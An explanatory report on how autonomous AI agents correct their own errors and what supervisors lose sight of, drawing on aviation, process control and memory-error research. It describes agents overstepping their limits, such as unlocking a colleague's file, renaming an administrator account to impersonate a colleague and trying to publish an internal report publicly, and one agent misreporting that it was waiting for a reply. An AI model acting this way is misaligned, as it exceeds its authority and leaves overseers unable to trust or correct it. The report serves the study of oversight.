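# Reliability and supervision in autonomous AI agents: what people can no longer see when agents correct their own errors

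## Agents, errors, self-correction and supervision

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools that read or change the world. It opens and edits files, runs programs and sends messages, choosing each action based on the result of the last, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Programmers were the first to take up agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls sampled from the company's developer customers, with smaller shares for customer service, sales and finance.

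Agents now correct many of their own errors in the middle of a task. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, catalogued 1,403 errors, of which the agents resolved 725. Each repair brings an agent closer to finishing its task, but it may also prevent an interruption or a visible failure, which is often how the people responsible for the agent learn how it behaves.

### The loop, the harness and a shared folder

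According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent works in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs to check something with a person. A step is one turn of the loop, including the agent's reasoning, its action and the resulting observation. A run is the full sequence of steps an agent takes on one task; many papers call it a trajectory or a trace. The agent chooses each action based on its goal and everything the run has produced so far, so an error message from one step becomes input to the next. This lets an agent correct itself without any additional mechanism, though developers often add one.

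A model by itself only produces output such as text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this output into actions and supplies tools, permissions, memory, logs and checks. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines what the model sees, how observations return to it, how the system recovers from failures and when a run may stop. Some correction therefore happens in the harness, for instance when it resends a request that timed out, and the model may not be informed. The harness also keeps the log, a record of the agent's actions and observations. An agent's own summary of its work is separate from the log and may not match it.

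Suppose a team leader asks an agent to sort the loose files in a shared folder into subfolders by year. The harness gives the agent tools to list, read, move, copy and delete files and to change their access settings. The agent works under the team leader's account, which has the right to do all of these things. It lists the folder, reads some files to find their dates, and starts moving them. At the twentieth step it tries to move a budget spreadsheet into the subfolder for 2025, and the file server returns "permission denied". Neither the agent nor the team leader knows that a colleague in accounts has locked the spreadsheet because auditors are working from it.

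The same two words could have come from several places. Here the refusal came from the file server, but in another set-up it might come from the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes two layers of a harness, a sandbox that sets the boundary the agent cannot cross and permissions that determine which actions inside that boundary it may take without asking. A refusal can come from a leftover setting that nobody cares about or from a limit someone set on purpose. The message often looks the same in both cases, but the right response is different.

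### Errors and failures

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from correct service. They stressed that many errors never reach the outside of the system. For an agent, an error is a wrong state or decision during a run, and a failure is a run that does not deliver what was asked.

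In the shared folder example, the error is the agent's false assumption that it could move the spreadsheet, and the "permission denied" message is a sign of that error. The run fails only if the folder is still untidy when it ends. If the agent had filed an invoice under the wrong year, the server would have moved the file without reporting a problem. This would be a silent error, one that produces no error message or other visible signal when it occurs.

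In a run recorded by Duan and colleagues, an agent made an error and corrected it within a few steps. The agent was looking up a flight on Delta's website, and at step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. At step 4 it typed "SEA", for Seattle, into the address bar. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to resume the query. If such a query then succeeds, the flight it returns does not show that an error occurred.

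An agent that succeeds in this sense, for example by sorting a folder perfectly, may still have broken a rule along the way. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish task completion from policy-compliant completion, which also requires every action to be authorised. In their account, an agent may recover from a malformed tool call, but an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure whatever the final answer.

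### What an agent can do about "permission denied"

Self-correction occurs when an agent resolves its own error without outside help. Duan and colleagues call this self-recovery. They include the retry and reflection routines built into the agent, and they judge self-recovery by whether the agent resolves the particular error, even if the whole task later fails. The agent does not need to diagnose the error. In one of their examples, an agent keeps switching between two product pages, although it already has the information it needs, and then selects the right product. The loop ends, but the record does not show when the agent recognised it.

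An agent can also respond to an error by asking for help. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it pauses and asks whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. The person who answers learns that something went wrong, which they might not if the agent fetched the policy and resubmitted the charge by itself.

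Back in the shared folder, the agent has at least five ways to proceed alone.

| Form of self-correction | What the agent does | What changes outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Sends the same move command again | Nothing, if the server refuses again |
| Change the arguments | Corrects the file path, or names another destination | Nothing if refused; otherwise the file moves, perhaps to a place nobody chose |
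| Choose another route | Copies the spreadsheet into the 2025 subfolder and leaves the original where it is | Two copies exist, and their contents can drift apart |
| Undo | Moves related invoices back beside the spreadsheet | The folder returns to its earlier arrangement, as far as the agent can restore it |
| Remove the obstacle | Unlocks the spreadsheet through its access settings, then moves it | The colleague's lock disappears, and the auditors may lose track of the file |

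A state-changing action, such as copying a file or lifting a lock, alters something outside the agent, whereas reading a policy or repeating a refused command does not. Removing the obstacle leaves the tidiest folder, but it is also the correction most likely to hurt somebody.

The boundary is less clear than it appears in the table. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model generates the request afresh on each retry, so a seemingly harmless second attempt may differ from the first in form and content. Conventional software guards against duplicates by attaching a key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat, but a key derived from the original request may not match the new one. This hardly matters when the agent is moving a file, but it might mean paying twice when the request is for a payment.

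A harness can often restore an agent's internal state to an earlier point, but this doesn't undo what the agent did to other systems. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat. The agent was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory. It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

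When an agent's first route is blocked, the alternative it finds can be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. Agents are useful because they persist when a first attempt fails, and this one had the technical access to try something else. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against inferring authority from access, because the more general the interface, the less an available operation implies that anyone has approved its use. Nobody told the agent to unlock the spreadsheet, even though the team leader's account makes it possible.

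### Three modes of supervision

A supervisor is the person or team responsible for judging what an agent does and able to stop or change its actions. Supervisors can approve each action before it happens, watch the run and interrupt it, or judge only the result. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses the common labels "in the loop" for approving, "on the loop" for watching, and "out of the loop" for leaving the agent to act alone with occasional guidance. In practice, supervisors mix these approaches. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that they monitored runs and reviewed finished work, but also set limits beforehand and planned jointly with the agent. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so practice elsewhere may vary more widely. Limits and plans shape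 what an agent will do, but they alone don't show a supervisor which errors occur.

**Approving each action.** The team leader receives a request to move the spreadsheet and agrees to it. Nothing about the request looks wrong, because the refusal comes afterwards. The error shows when the agent makes the same request again or asks to change the file's access settings. The team leader can then refuse, and perhaps ring accounts, before anything has changed. This works only if the harness submits such actions for approval and the team leader reads them. Someone who approved a general plan to "sort files by year" would have no chance to notice.

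*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that as chains of action grow longer and more complex, it becomes impossible for people to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to request approval for each action by default, but in August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

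**Watching and interrupting.** The agent acts without waiting, and the supervisor follows a display or responds to alerts. "Permission denied" appears on the team leader's screen, perhaps one line among several hundred, and the command that unlocks the file may follow a second later. Whether the team leader sees the error depends on their attention and on what triggers an alert. An alert for every refusal would flag it, but an alert only for stalled runs would miss it because this run never stalls. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes more generally that an operator who sees every tool call may still miss the one that matters.

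As people gain experience with agents, they seem to shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which is plausible, but the interruption rate cannot show how many errors users missed.

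In outcome-level review, the team leader judges only the result, opening the folder when the run is over. If the agent gave up on the spreadsheet, the file is still out of place, and the team leader has a reason to ask why. If the agent unlocked and moved it, every file is in its place, and nobody sees the permission error unless the agent's summary mentions it or someone opens the log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people must therefore supervise during execution. When an action can't be reversed, such as sending an email to a customer, even a perfect review of the result comes too late to prevent the harm.

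### The trade-off in two forms

Under outcome-level review, people learn much of what they know about an agent from its failures. Suppose the agent makes ten errors in a month of tidying, each of which would leave a file visibly out of place if uncorrected. If the agent corrects nine of them itself, the team leader has one misplaced file to ask about instead of ten. The folder is in far better order, but the team leader knows much less about how it got that way. This worry predates AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can leave people poorly prepared for the moments when they must step in.

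In the weak form of the trade-off, self-correction removes information unless someone deliberately keeps it. Avižienis and colleagues described a version of this for computer hardware and software. Masking, the systematic use of spare capacity to compensate for faults, can "conceal a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". They added that practical designs therefore generally combine masking with error detection. On this view, error detection can remedy the loss of information, but someone has to decide to build and use it.

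Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, come close to the weak form with what they call the reduced-supervision paradox. Agents become more valuable as people inspect them less, but accountability then depends on whatever replaces the inspection. They argue that verification moves into permissions, records, checkpoints and means of repair, and they looked for these in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6 and recovery mechanisms in 2. Undisclosed controls may exist, so the counts measure what outsiders can find out and are weak evidence of what companies have built.

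In its strong form, the claim is that any gain in autonomous recovery reduces supervision, whatever anyone records. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns general-purpose AI in policing, similarly argues that analytical work can be automated as promised only to the extent that people relax their oversight. It reasons that a reviewer can find an error in an analysis only by already knowing the right answer or by working it out independently, which uses up the labour that automation was supposed to save. A parallel argument for agents would be that a log of every corrected error helps only a supervisor who spends time reading it.

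Timing also supports the strong form. A team leader can learn from a complete log that the agent lifted the lock, but by then it is too late to prevent it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that a person who is asked only after an agent has taken an irreversible action has been notified but has no control. Supervision requires both knowing what happened and being able to stop it, and a remedy for losing one may not restore the other.

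The weak form would be wrong if supervisors kept learning about corrected errors without anyone arranging for it, for example because agents reliably reported them without being asked. A single workable arrangement could refute the strong form if agents recovered more often under it while supervisors learned as much as before and could still stop the actions that matter. Testing either form means following errors from the agent's correction, through its report, to the person who judges the run.

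## What aircraft, control rooms and computer memory showed about automatic correction

Machines corrected their own errors long before AI agents did, often with a person standing by to take over if the correction failed. Industrial controllers and autopilots gave early evidence of what that person stops seeing. Computer memory, by contrast, counts the errors it constantly repairs.

### Bainbridge on how automatic systems should fail

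*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants where automatic equipment handles normal operation and a human operator takes over in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge briefly notes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. A controller counteracts any change in the quantity it is holding steady, so the operator does not see the warning trend until it is beyond control.

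Suppose a controller keeps the liquid in a tank at a fixed level, and the tank begins to leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the reading on the level gauge stays the same. As the leak grows, the valve opens more, and the gauge still shows nothing unusual. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to drop, so the operator discovers the leak only when it is large and the controller can no longer compensate for it.

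Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Engineers of the time counted "graceful degradation", a gradual decline in performance, among the advantages of people over machines. She did not want computers to imitate it, because a gradual decline makes a failure harder to notice. She also wanted automatic equipment to monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement, which for the tank might mean an alarm on the valve as well as on the level. She advised that a system should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap, but this does not work for an aircraft in flight, which a person or a machine has to keep stable.

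The better-known part of the paper is about what automation does to the operator. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target. Operators also need time to get a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to do this, which nobody can do in an emergency. Something is usually wrong when the operator has to step in, so the job then requires more skill than usual.

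Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people monitoring a system can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it impossible for an operator to check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can.

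One remedy she considered was to have the computer make decisions by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, so that supervision remains possible even where this is technically less efficient. She rejected artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because operators who rarely intervene get little practice on the job.

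### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board when its outer right engine lost power. Losing one engine at cruising altitude is not an emergency on a 747, and the crew had more than three minutes to respond, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). But the aircraft fell from about 41,000 feet to 9,500 feet before the captain could stabilise it.

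Without thrust from the outer right engine, the remaining engines swing the nose to the right and the right wing drops. Pilots learn to counter this mainly with the rudder, which the 747's autopilot could not use. The autopilot instead held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, up to a limit of about 23 degrees, and it needed more of that range as the aircraft slowed. The flight recorder captured this sequence.

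| Time | What the autopilot did | What the crew could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 to 10:12:40 | Turned the wheel about 7° left when the engine failed to speed up with the others | Engine gauges that did not respond to the throttle; airspeed steady at about 250 knots; wings almost level |
| 10:12:42 to 10:13:10 | Turned the wheel to about 20° left after the engine flamed out | A warning light for that engine's generator; airspeed falling to 243 knots; wings still almost level |
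| 10:13:43 | Reached its limit of 22.9° | Airspeed still falling; wings still almost level |
| 10:13:58 to 10:14:33 | Held the wheel near the limit while the aircraft rolled to the right | A right bank on the attitude indicator, growing from zero to 23° |
| 10:14:50 | Stopped, because the captain disconnected it | A right bank of 64°, with the nose below the horizon |

For more than two and a half minutes, the instrument that pilots use to judge bank showed an almost level aircraft. The heading changed by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. The NTSB concluded that, apart from the airspeed, the only sign in the cockpit of the worsening control problem was the position of the control wheel. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly scan it.

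The autopilot's corrections masked less of the problem in the last minute. From 10:13:58 the attitude indicator showed the growing roll, right beside the airspeed indicator that the captain was watching. He was trying to recover speed and did not notice the roll until he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down by hand. Within a few seconds the control wheel returned to its centre, removing the correction that had been holding the aircraft. The 747 fell more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds and rolled through almost a full circle. The pilots were in cloud, and when the horizon line on their instruments stood vertical, they believed that the instruments had failed. The captain regained control after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. The aircraft had lost large parts of its tail surfaces, and two people were seriously injured.

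The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Boeing's training manual told pilots to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disengage the autopilot. Had the captain done so, he would have had to make the growing correction himself, and the NTSB thought he would probably have been more alert to it.

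The same engine had lost thrust on two other flights in the previous four days. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and flew on. The logbook recorded both episodes, and mechanics inspected the engine and replaced several parts. But the logbook does not list the main fuel control, where investigators later found wear. The engine failed a third time even though mechanics had a record of the earlier recoveries and had acted on it.

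### Poor feedback or too much reliability

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used this accident to argue that critics were wrong to blame automation itself. He asked readers to imagine one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer. From either captain's point of view, the flying has been automated. But a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", while the autopilot made the same correction without any warning. Norman concluded that the problem was missing feedback, which could be fixed without reducing automation.

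Another of his cases gives this some support. In a voluntary incident report from 1987, a second officer noticed that the fuel level was dropping in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing and then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. It was leaking fuel heavily, and the autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds. The wheel's position had been visible, but nobody noticed it until the second officer's remark made the captain look around.

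Norman also described a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft hit the ground on Cape Cod while the captain, who was apparently incapacitated, was flying. The first officer made his required calls and got no answer, but this did not alarm him because the captain rarely answered. Norman took the case as evidence that people can drop out of the loop even without automation. Another possible reading is that the first officer had learned from experience that the captain's silence meant nothing.

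Norman thought designers leave feedback out because the automation does not need it. A designer asked to build a device that controls something has finished once the device controls it, so information for the operator becomes an extra. He admitted that supplying this information well is difficult. The turning wheel was technically feedback, but during an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed it again despite having read the incident report. Alarms for every threshold would be worse. Norman wanted something closer to the ordinary talk of a good crew, but wrote that nobody yet knew how to build it.

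Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, puts more weight on reliability itself. Her *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

The two accounts predict different things. If two autopilots were equally reliable but only one announced when it was compensating more than usual, Norman would expect its crew to catch many more developing faults, and would not expect this advantage to shrink much as autopilots improved. If both made the same announcements but one was far more reliable, Endsley would expect the crew with the more reliable autopilot to be less aware of what the autopilot was doing and slower to take over. Bainbridge had expected something similar, remarking that an operator will not watch a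 display of target values if the control system hardly ever fails.

Endsley and Norman disagree less than they first seem to. Endsley includes interface design among the remedies for her conundrum, so she thinks feedback has some use. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman summarised his old argument as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. The remaining dispute is over how much good feedback can restore the awareness that supervisors lose when automation is reliable. Flight 006 doesn't settle this, because the autopilot was silent and the crew had also had almost ten hours of uneventful flying. The captain failed to see the roll on a working instrument, which suggests that feedback alone would not always be enough, although the failed engine was also distracting him.

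Norman's position fits the weak form of the trade-off between self-correction and supervision, in which correction removes information unless somebody keeps it. Endsley's position gives some support to the strong form, because it implies that people may stop using the information even when it is available.

### Memory that corrects and counts

Bits in a server's memory sometimes flip because of electrical interference, cosmic rays or a damaged cell. Most servers protect against this with an error-correcting code, which stores extra check bits alongside the data.

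A small code with four data bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three check bits shows how this works. The first check bit records whether *a*, *b* and *d* contain an odd number of ones. The second does the same for *a*, *c* and *d*, and the third for *b*, *c* and *d*. If *b* flips, the first and third checks no longer match the data, but the second still does. Only *b* belongs to the first and third groups but not the second, so the memory controller can flip it back. An eighth bit records whether the other seven contain an odd number of ones. If two bits flip, some of the group checks fail but the overall check still matches, so the controller can tell that the data are wrong but not which bits to change.

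When computer memory corrects an error, the program that asked for the data receives the right value and no sign of the correction. But the hardware counts each correction, and whoever runs the server can see the count.

Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009) used those counters in *DRAM Errors in the Wild* to test whether corrected errors predict uncorrectable ones. They studied most of Google's servers, tens of thousands of machines on six hardware platforms, from January 2006 to June 2008. A central system collected each machine's memory error records every ten minutes. About a third of the machines had at least one corrected error per year, while only 1.3% had an uncorrectable error. After an uncorrectable error, Google shut the machine down and replaced the memory module.

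Corrected errors were a strong relative predictor of uncorrectable ones. On the three platforms with enough data, a module was 27 to 431 times as likely to have an uncorrectable error in a month with corrected errors as in a month without them. In the month after a corrected error, the risk was still 9 to 47 times as high as after a month without one. Between 65% and 80% of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected error in the same month, while the other 20% to 35% did not.

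Even after a corrected error, the absolute risk of an uncorrectable one was low, between 0.1% and 2.3% per month according to the journal version of *DRAM Errors in the Wild*. At 2.3%, if a company replaced every module with a corrected error, then for each module that would have had an uncorrectable error that month, it would discard more than 40 that would not. Schroeder and colleagues tried statistical models that also used the type of module and the errors elsewhere in the machine, but the predictions did not improve significantly. They concluded that early replacement makes sense only where downtime is very expensive.

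The warning seems to work because a damaged cell keeps producing errors. Among modules with corrected errors, the worst fifth produced over 94% of those errors. StorageMojo's *DRAM errors soft and hard* (2012) summarises a later study by Andy Hwang, Ioan Stefanovici and Bianca Schroeder that covered two supercomputers at US national laboratories, a Canadian computing cluster and 20,000 Google servers. The researchers also found that repeating errors were common, and that some memory locations become error-prone without failing permanently.

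The pattern does not hold for all hardware. In six years of data on ten models of flash drive in Google's data centres, the rate of raw bit errors did not predict uncorrectable ones. Even in memory, a high count of corrected errors can reflect a heavy workload as well as a growing fault. Schroeder and colleagues found two to three times as many corrected errors on heavily used machines as on lightly used ones at the same temperature, and suspected that the busy machines read their defective cells more often.

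### What carries over to AI agents

Computer memory shows that automatic recovery can improve without hiding errors from people. The code corrects just as many errors with the counter as without it, and reading the counter takes almost no human attention. A harness could likewise count refused commands and repeated calls without making the agent any less persistent. The flash drives show that we would need to measure whether such counts warn of an agent's failures. A damaged memory cell stays damaged, whereas an agent's error may come from something peculiar to one task.

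The comparison between agents and computer memory is weakest on error detection. Check bits give a memory controller a definite test of whether data have changed, and it can count each correction. The test can fail, since three flipped bits can look like one and lead the controller to "repair" the wrong bit. An agent sorting a shared folder has no equivalent test for whether an invoice is filed under the right year. If it misfiles an invoice and later moves it to the right place while tidying something else, it has corrected an error without registering it. It can also move a correctly filed invoice to the wrong place and describe that as a correction.

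Unlike an agent, the autopilot on Flight 006 also had only one way to compensate and a fixed limit, so an engineer could have added an alarm at, say, 15 degrees of wheel. Norman pointed out that any competent programmer could write an alarm for a specific case like this, and that the unsolved problem was the next, slightly different anomaly. Agents mostly face these new anomalies. If the file server blocks an agent from moving a spreadsheet, the agent may retry, make a copy or remove a colleague's lock, and no single measurement shows how far it has gone.

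Agents also have advantages that the autopilot lacked. Most can stop safely partway through a task, so Bainbridge's advice to shut down when doing so does little harm suits a folder-sorting agent much better than a 747. They can also use language. Norman imagined a first officer remarking that the corrections were getting larger, and an agent can now write this to its supervisor during a run, provided it has noticed that it is correcting anything.

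## How self-correction raises an agent's success rate

An agent's chance of finishing a long task depends heavily on how many of its own errors it corrects. A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a run has *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent corrects any given error with probability *r*, its recovery rate. Each step then leaves an uncorrected error behind with probability *e*(1 − *r*). If a single uncorrected error makes the run fail, the run succeeds with probability

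(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

For an agent that makes an error in 2% of its steps, the formula gives these results.

| Recovery rate *r* | Success rate over 100 steps | Run length at which half of all runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 34 steps |
| 0.5 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.9 | 82% | 346 steps |

Success depends only on the product *e*(1 − *r*), the rate of uncorrected errors, so an agent that corrects 90% of its errors succeeds as often as one that makes a tenth as many and corrects none. A supervisor who sees only results cannot tell the two apart, even though the second agent's successes are error-free and about five in six of the first agent's successes include at least one error that it corrected.

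The model assumes that errors are independent, so one error does not make another more likely, and correcting one does not change the chance of correcting the next. Measurements contradict both assumptions. TRAVERSE, a study of agents' runs, found that errors cluster, and Duan and colleagues found that an agent's chance of correcting an error varies with the errors it has already corrected.

Self-correction raises the success rate much less when errors cluster in some runs. Suppose errors still average two per 100-step run, but they all fall in a third of the runs, six to each. Without correction, 67% of runs succeed, compared with 13% when errors are independent. With a recovery rate of 0.9, 84% succeed. Self-correction thus adds about 18 percentage points, compared with 69 when errors are independent. The formula helps explain why correction matters more in longer runs, but it is a poor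 way to predict a particular agent's success rate.

### Where corrections come from

Much self-correction starts with feedback from the environment, such as the "permission denied" message in the shared folder. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated survival world and found that most eventually got past errors that produced an explicit message. Stronger models used the message to revise their scripts promptly, while weaker ones often repeated commands until one worked. The same agents did worse when nothing prompted them, overlooking details they had read much earlier and sometimes leaving out the last steps of a procedure once its main loop had finished.

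Harnesses raise the success rate by automatically retrying failed requests. If a request fails one time in ten for random reasons, three attempts will all fail only one time in a thousand. But retries only help when the fault is temporary. If a spreadsheet stays locked, every attempt will fail.

An agent can also reflect on past attempts, as in Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. After failing a task, the agent writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. This suits a programming exercise with tests, where the agent learns that it has failed and can start afresh. It can't start afresh if the failed attempt included an action it can't undo, such as emailing a customer.

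PALADIN (2025) trains models on examples of failed tool calls and their repairs. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) also accounts for cost, dividing an agent's success rate by 1 + 0.5*C*, where *C* is the cost of its runs on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at the highest cost scores 0.60, and one that succeeds 70% of the time at a tenth of that cost scores 0.67. In tests on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, this score predicted to within 5% how far a recovery method fell short of the best one tested, but the prediction broke down when tool failures became erratic.

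### How often agents recover

ReInBench, a dataset Duan and colleagues published in October 2026, provides the most detailed count of self-correction. It covers 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, and moved information between applications. The desktop runs used two of Anthropic's Claude models and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the web runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.

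Two other AI models first marked the errors in each run independently. Three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and settled the labels by discussion. For each error, they recorded when it began, when the agent first showed that it had recognised it, and when the run met a stated criterion for recovery. Several failed attempts at one repair counted as a single error. The models and researchers could all have missed errors that left little trace in the record, and it is hard to say whether agents correct those more or less often than the errors that were counted.

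| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Corrected | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| All desktop tasks | 986 | 1,202 | 659 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |

No model did both kinds of task, so the 22-point gap could come from the model, the harness or the websites, and it isn't enough to conclude that errors on the web are harder to correct. The web records also lacked screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that an error had gone away.

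The desktop models can be compared more fairly because they attempted largely the same tasks. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both terms of the formula, making about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.0 against 1.9) and leaving a smaller share of them uncorrected (34% against 54%). Together these changes cut uncorrected errors per run by about two thirds, with slightly more of the reduction coming from making fewer errors than from correcting a larger share of them.

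A model's recovery rate is an average over very different cases. Duan and colleagues looked at the tasks on which at least one of the three desktop models corrected all its errors. All three did so on only 7.8% of these tasks, and only one did on 52.9%. A supervisor who knows that an agent corrects two thirds of its errors on average still knows little about how it will perform on a given task.

Most successful corrections were quick. The median time from the start of an error to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. When agents visibly recognised a problem, they usually did so within about a step, and on desktop tasks they completed 73.3% of those repairs within two further steps. The slowest corrections took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. These figures include only errors that the agents corrected, so a supervisor cannot use them to decide how long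 to wait before giving up on a correction. Duan and colleagues built a separate method, ReCoF, to predict which errors an agent will correct.

Their data also show why corrections are not independent of one another. After an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time, which would be a small, unplanned version of Reflexion within a single run. That may be part of the explanation, but it may also be that some types of error are both common and easy to fix, so they recur and the agent corrects them each time.

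### Corrected errors and completed tasks

Under the simple model, a run succeeds whenever the agent corrects all its errors and fails whenever it leaves one uncorrected. Duan and colleagues compared this prediction with the outcomes of 727 runs that contained errors.

| Errors corrected in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

About a fifth of the runs with uncorrected errors succeeded anyway, so some of those errors did not harm the result. Forty percent of the runs in which the agent corrected every known error still failed, perhaps because the annotators missed other errors.

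Runs in the middle row, where agents corrected some of their errors, succeeded no more often than runs where agents corrected none. This is probably because the middle row included more of the difficult tasks, since a run needs at least two errors to fall into the "some" group but only one to fall into the "none" group.

These are correlations, including the top row. On an easy task, an agent is more likely to correct its errors and also more likely to finish, even if neither causes the other. The recorded agents are also older models (the GPT-5 runs date from August 2025), so the percentages are out of date.

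### Corrections without visible recognition

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, nearly a quarter, the record contains no sign that the agent recognised its error. This was true of 150 of the 659 recoveries on desktop tasks and 22 of the 66 on web tasks. Duan and colleagues used a lenient test for recognition, accepting either an explicit acknowledgement or an action clearly aimed at the problem.

The agent that kept switching between two product pages is one such case. It wasted some steps but had nothing to undo. Such cases arguably inflate the recovery rate. If we count only recoveries where the agent visibly recognized its error, the rate across all 1,403 errors drops from 51.7% to 39.4%.

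Whether the agent recognised the error makes no difference to the success rate, because the error no longer blocks the task either way. But recognising it probably matters for the next error. An agent that recognises that it typed a city into the address bar can check where the cursor is before it types again. If it recovers without noticing the mistake, it has no reason to make that check, and it recovered only because the task happened to lead it past the error.

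An agent cannot later report a correction it never registered, and a harness that counts error messages and repeated calls may miss it too. In some of the 172 cases, the model may have registered the problem without writing it down. The annotators could judge only by the recorded reasoning and actions, and a supervisor has the same record or a worse one.

### Errors that newer agents fail to correct

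Newer models still struggle with errors that stay hidden. Hu, Li and colleagues (*Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, 2026) collected 619 failed runs by six models on desktop tasks that take more than 60 steps on average. They identified the decisive error in each run and replayed the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after it. The same agent then continued without being told that something was wrong. GPT 5.5 completed the task from 22% of these points and Claude Opus 4.8 from 24%.

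These numbers are lower than the recovery rates of the older agents in ReInBench, but the test was harder. Every run started from an error that the same agent had already failed to correct, and the agent had to complete the whole task to count as having recovered. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started from scratch, so the errors left for this test were the hardest for it to correct.

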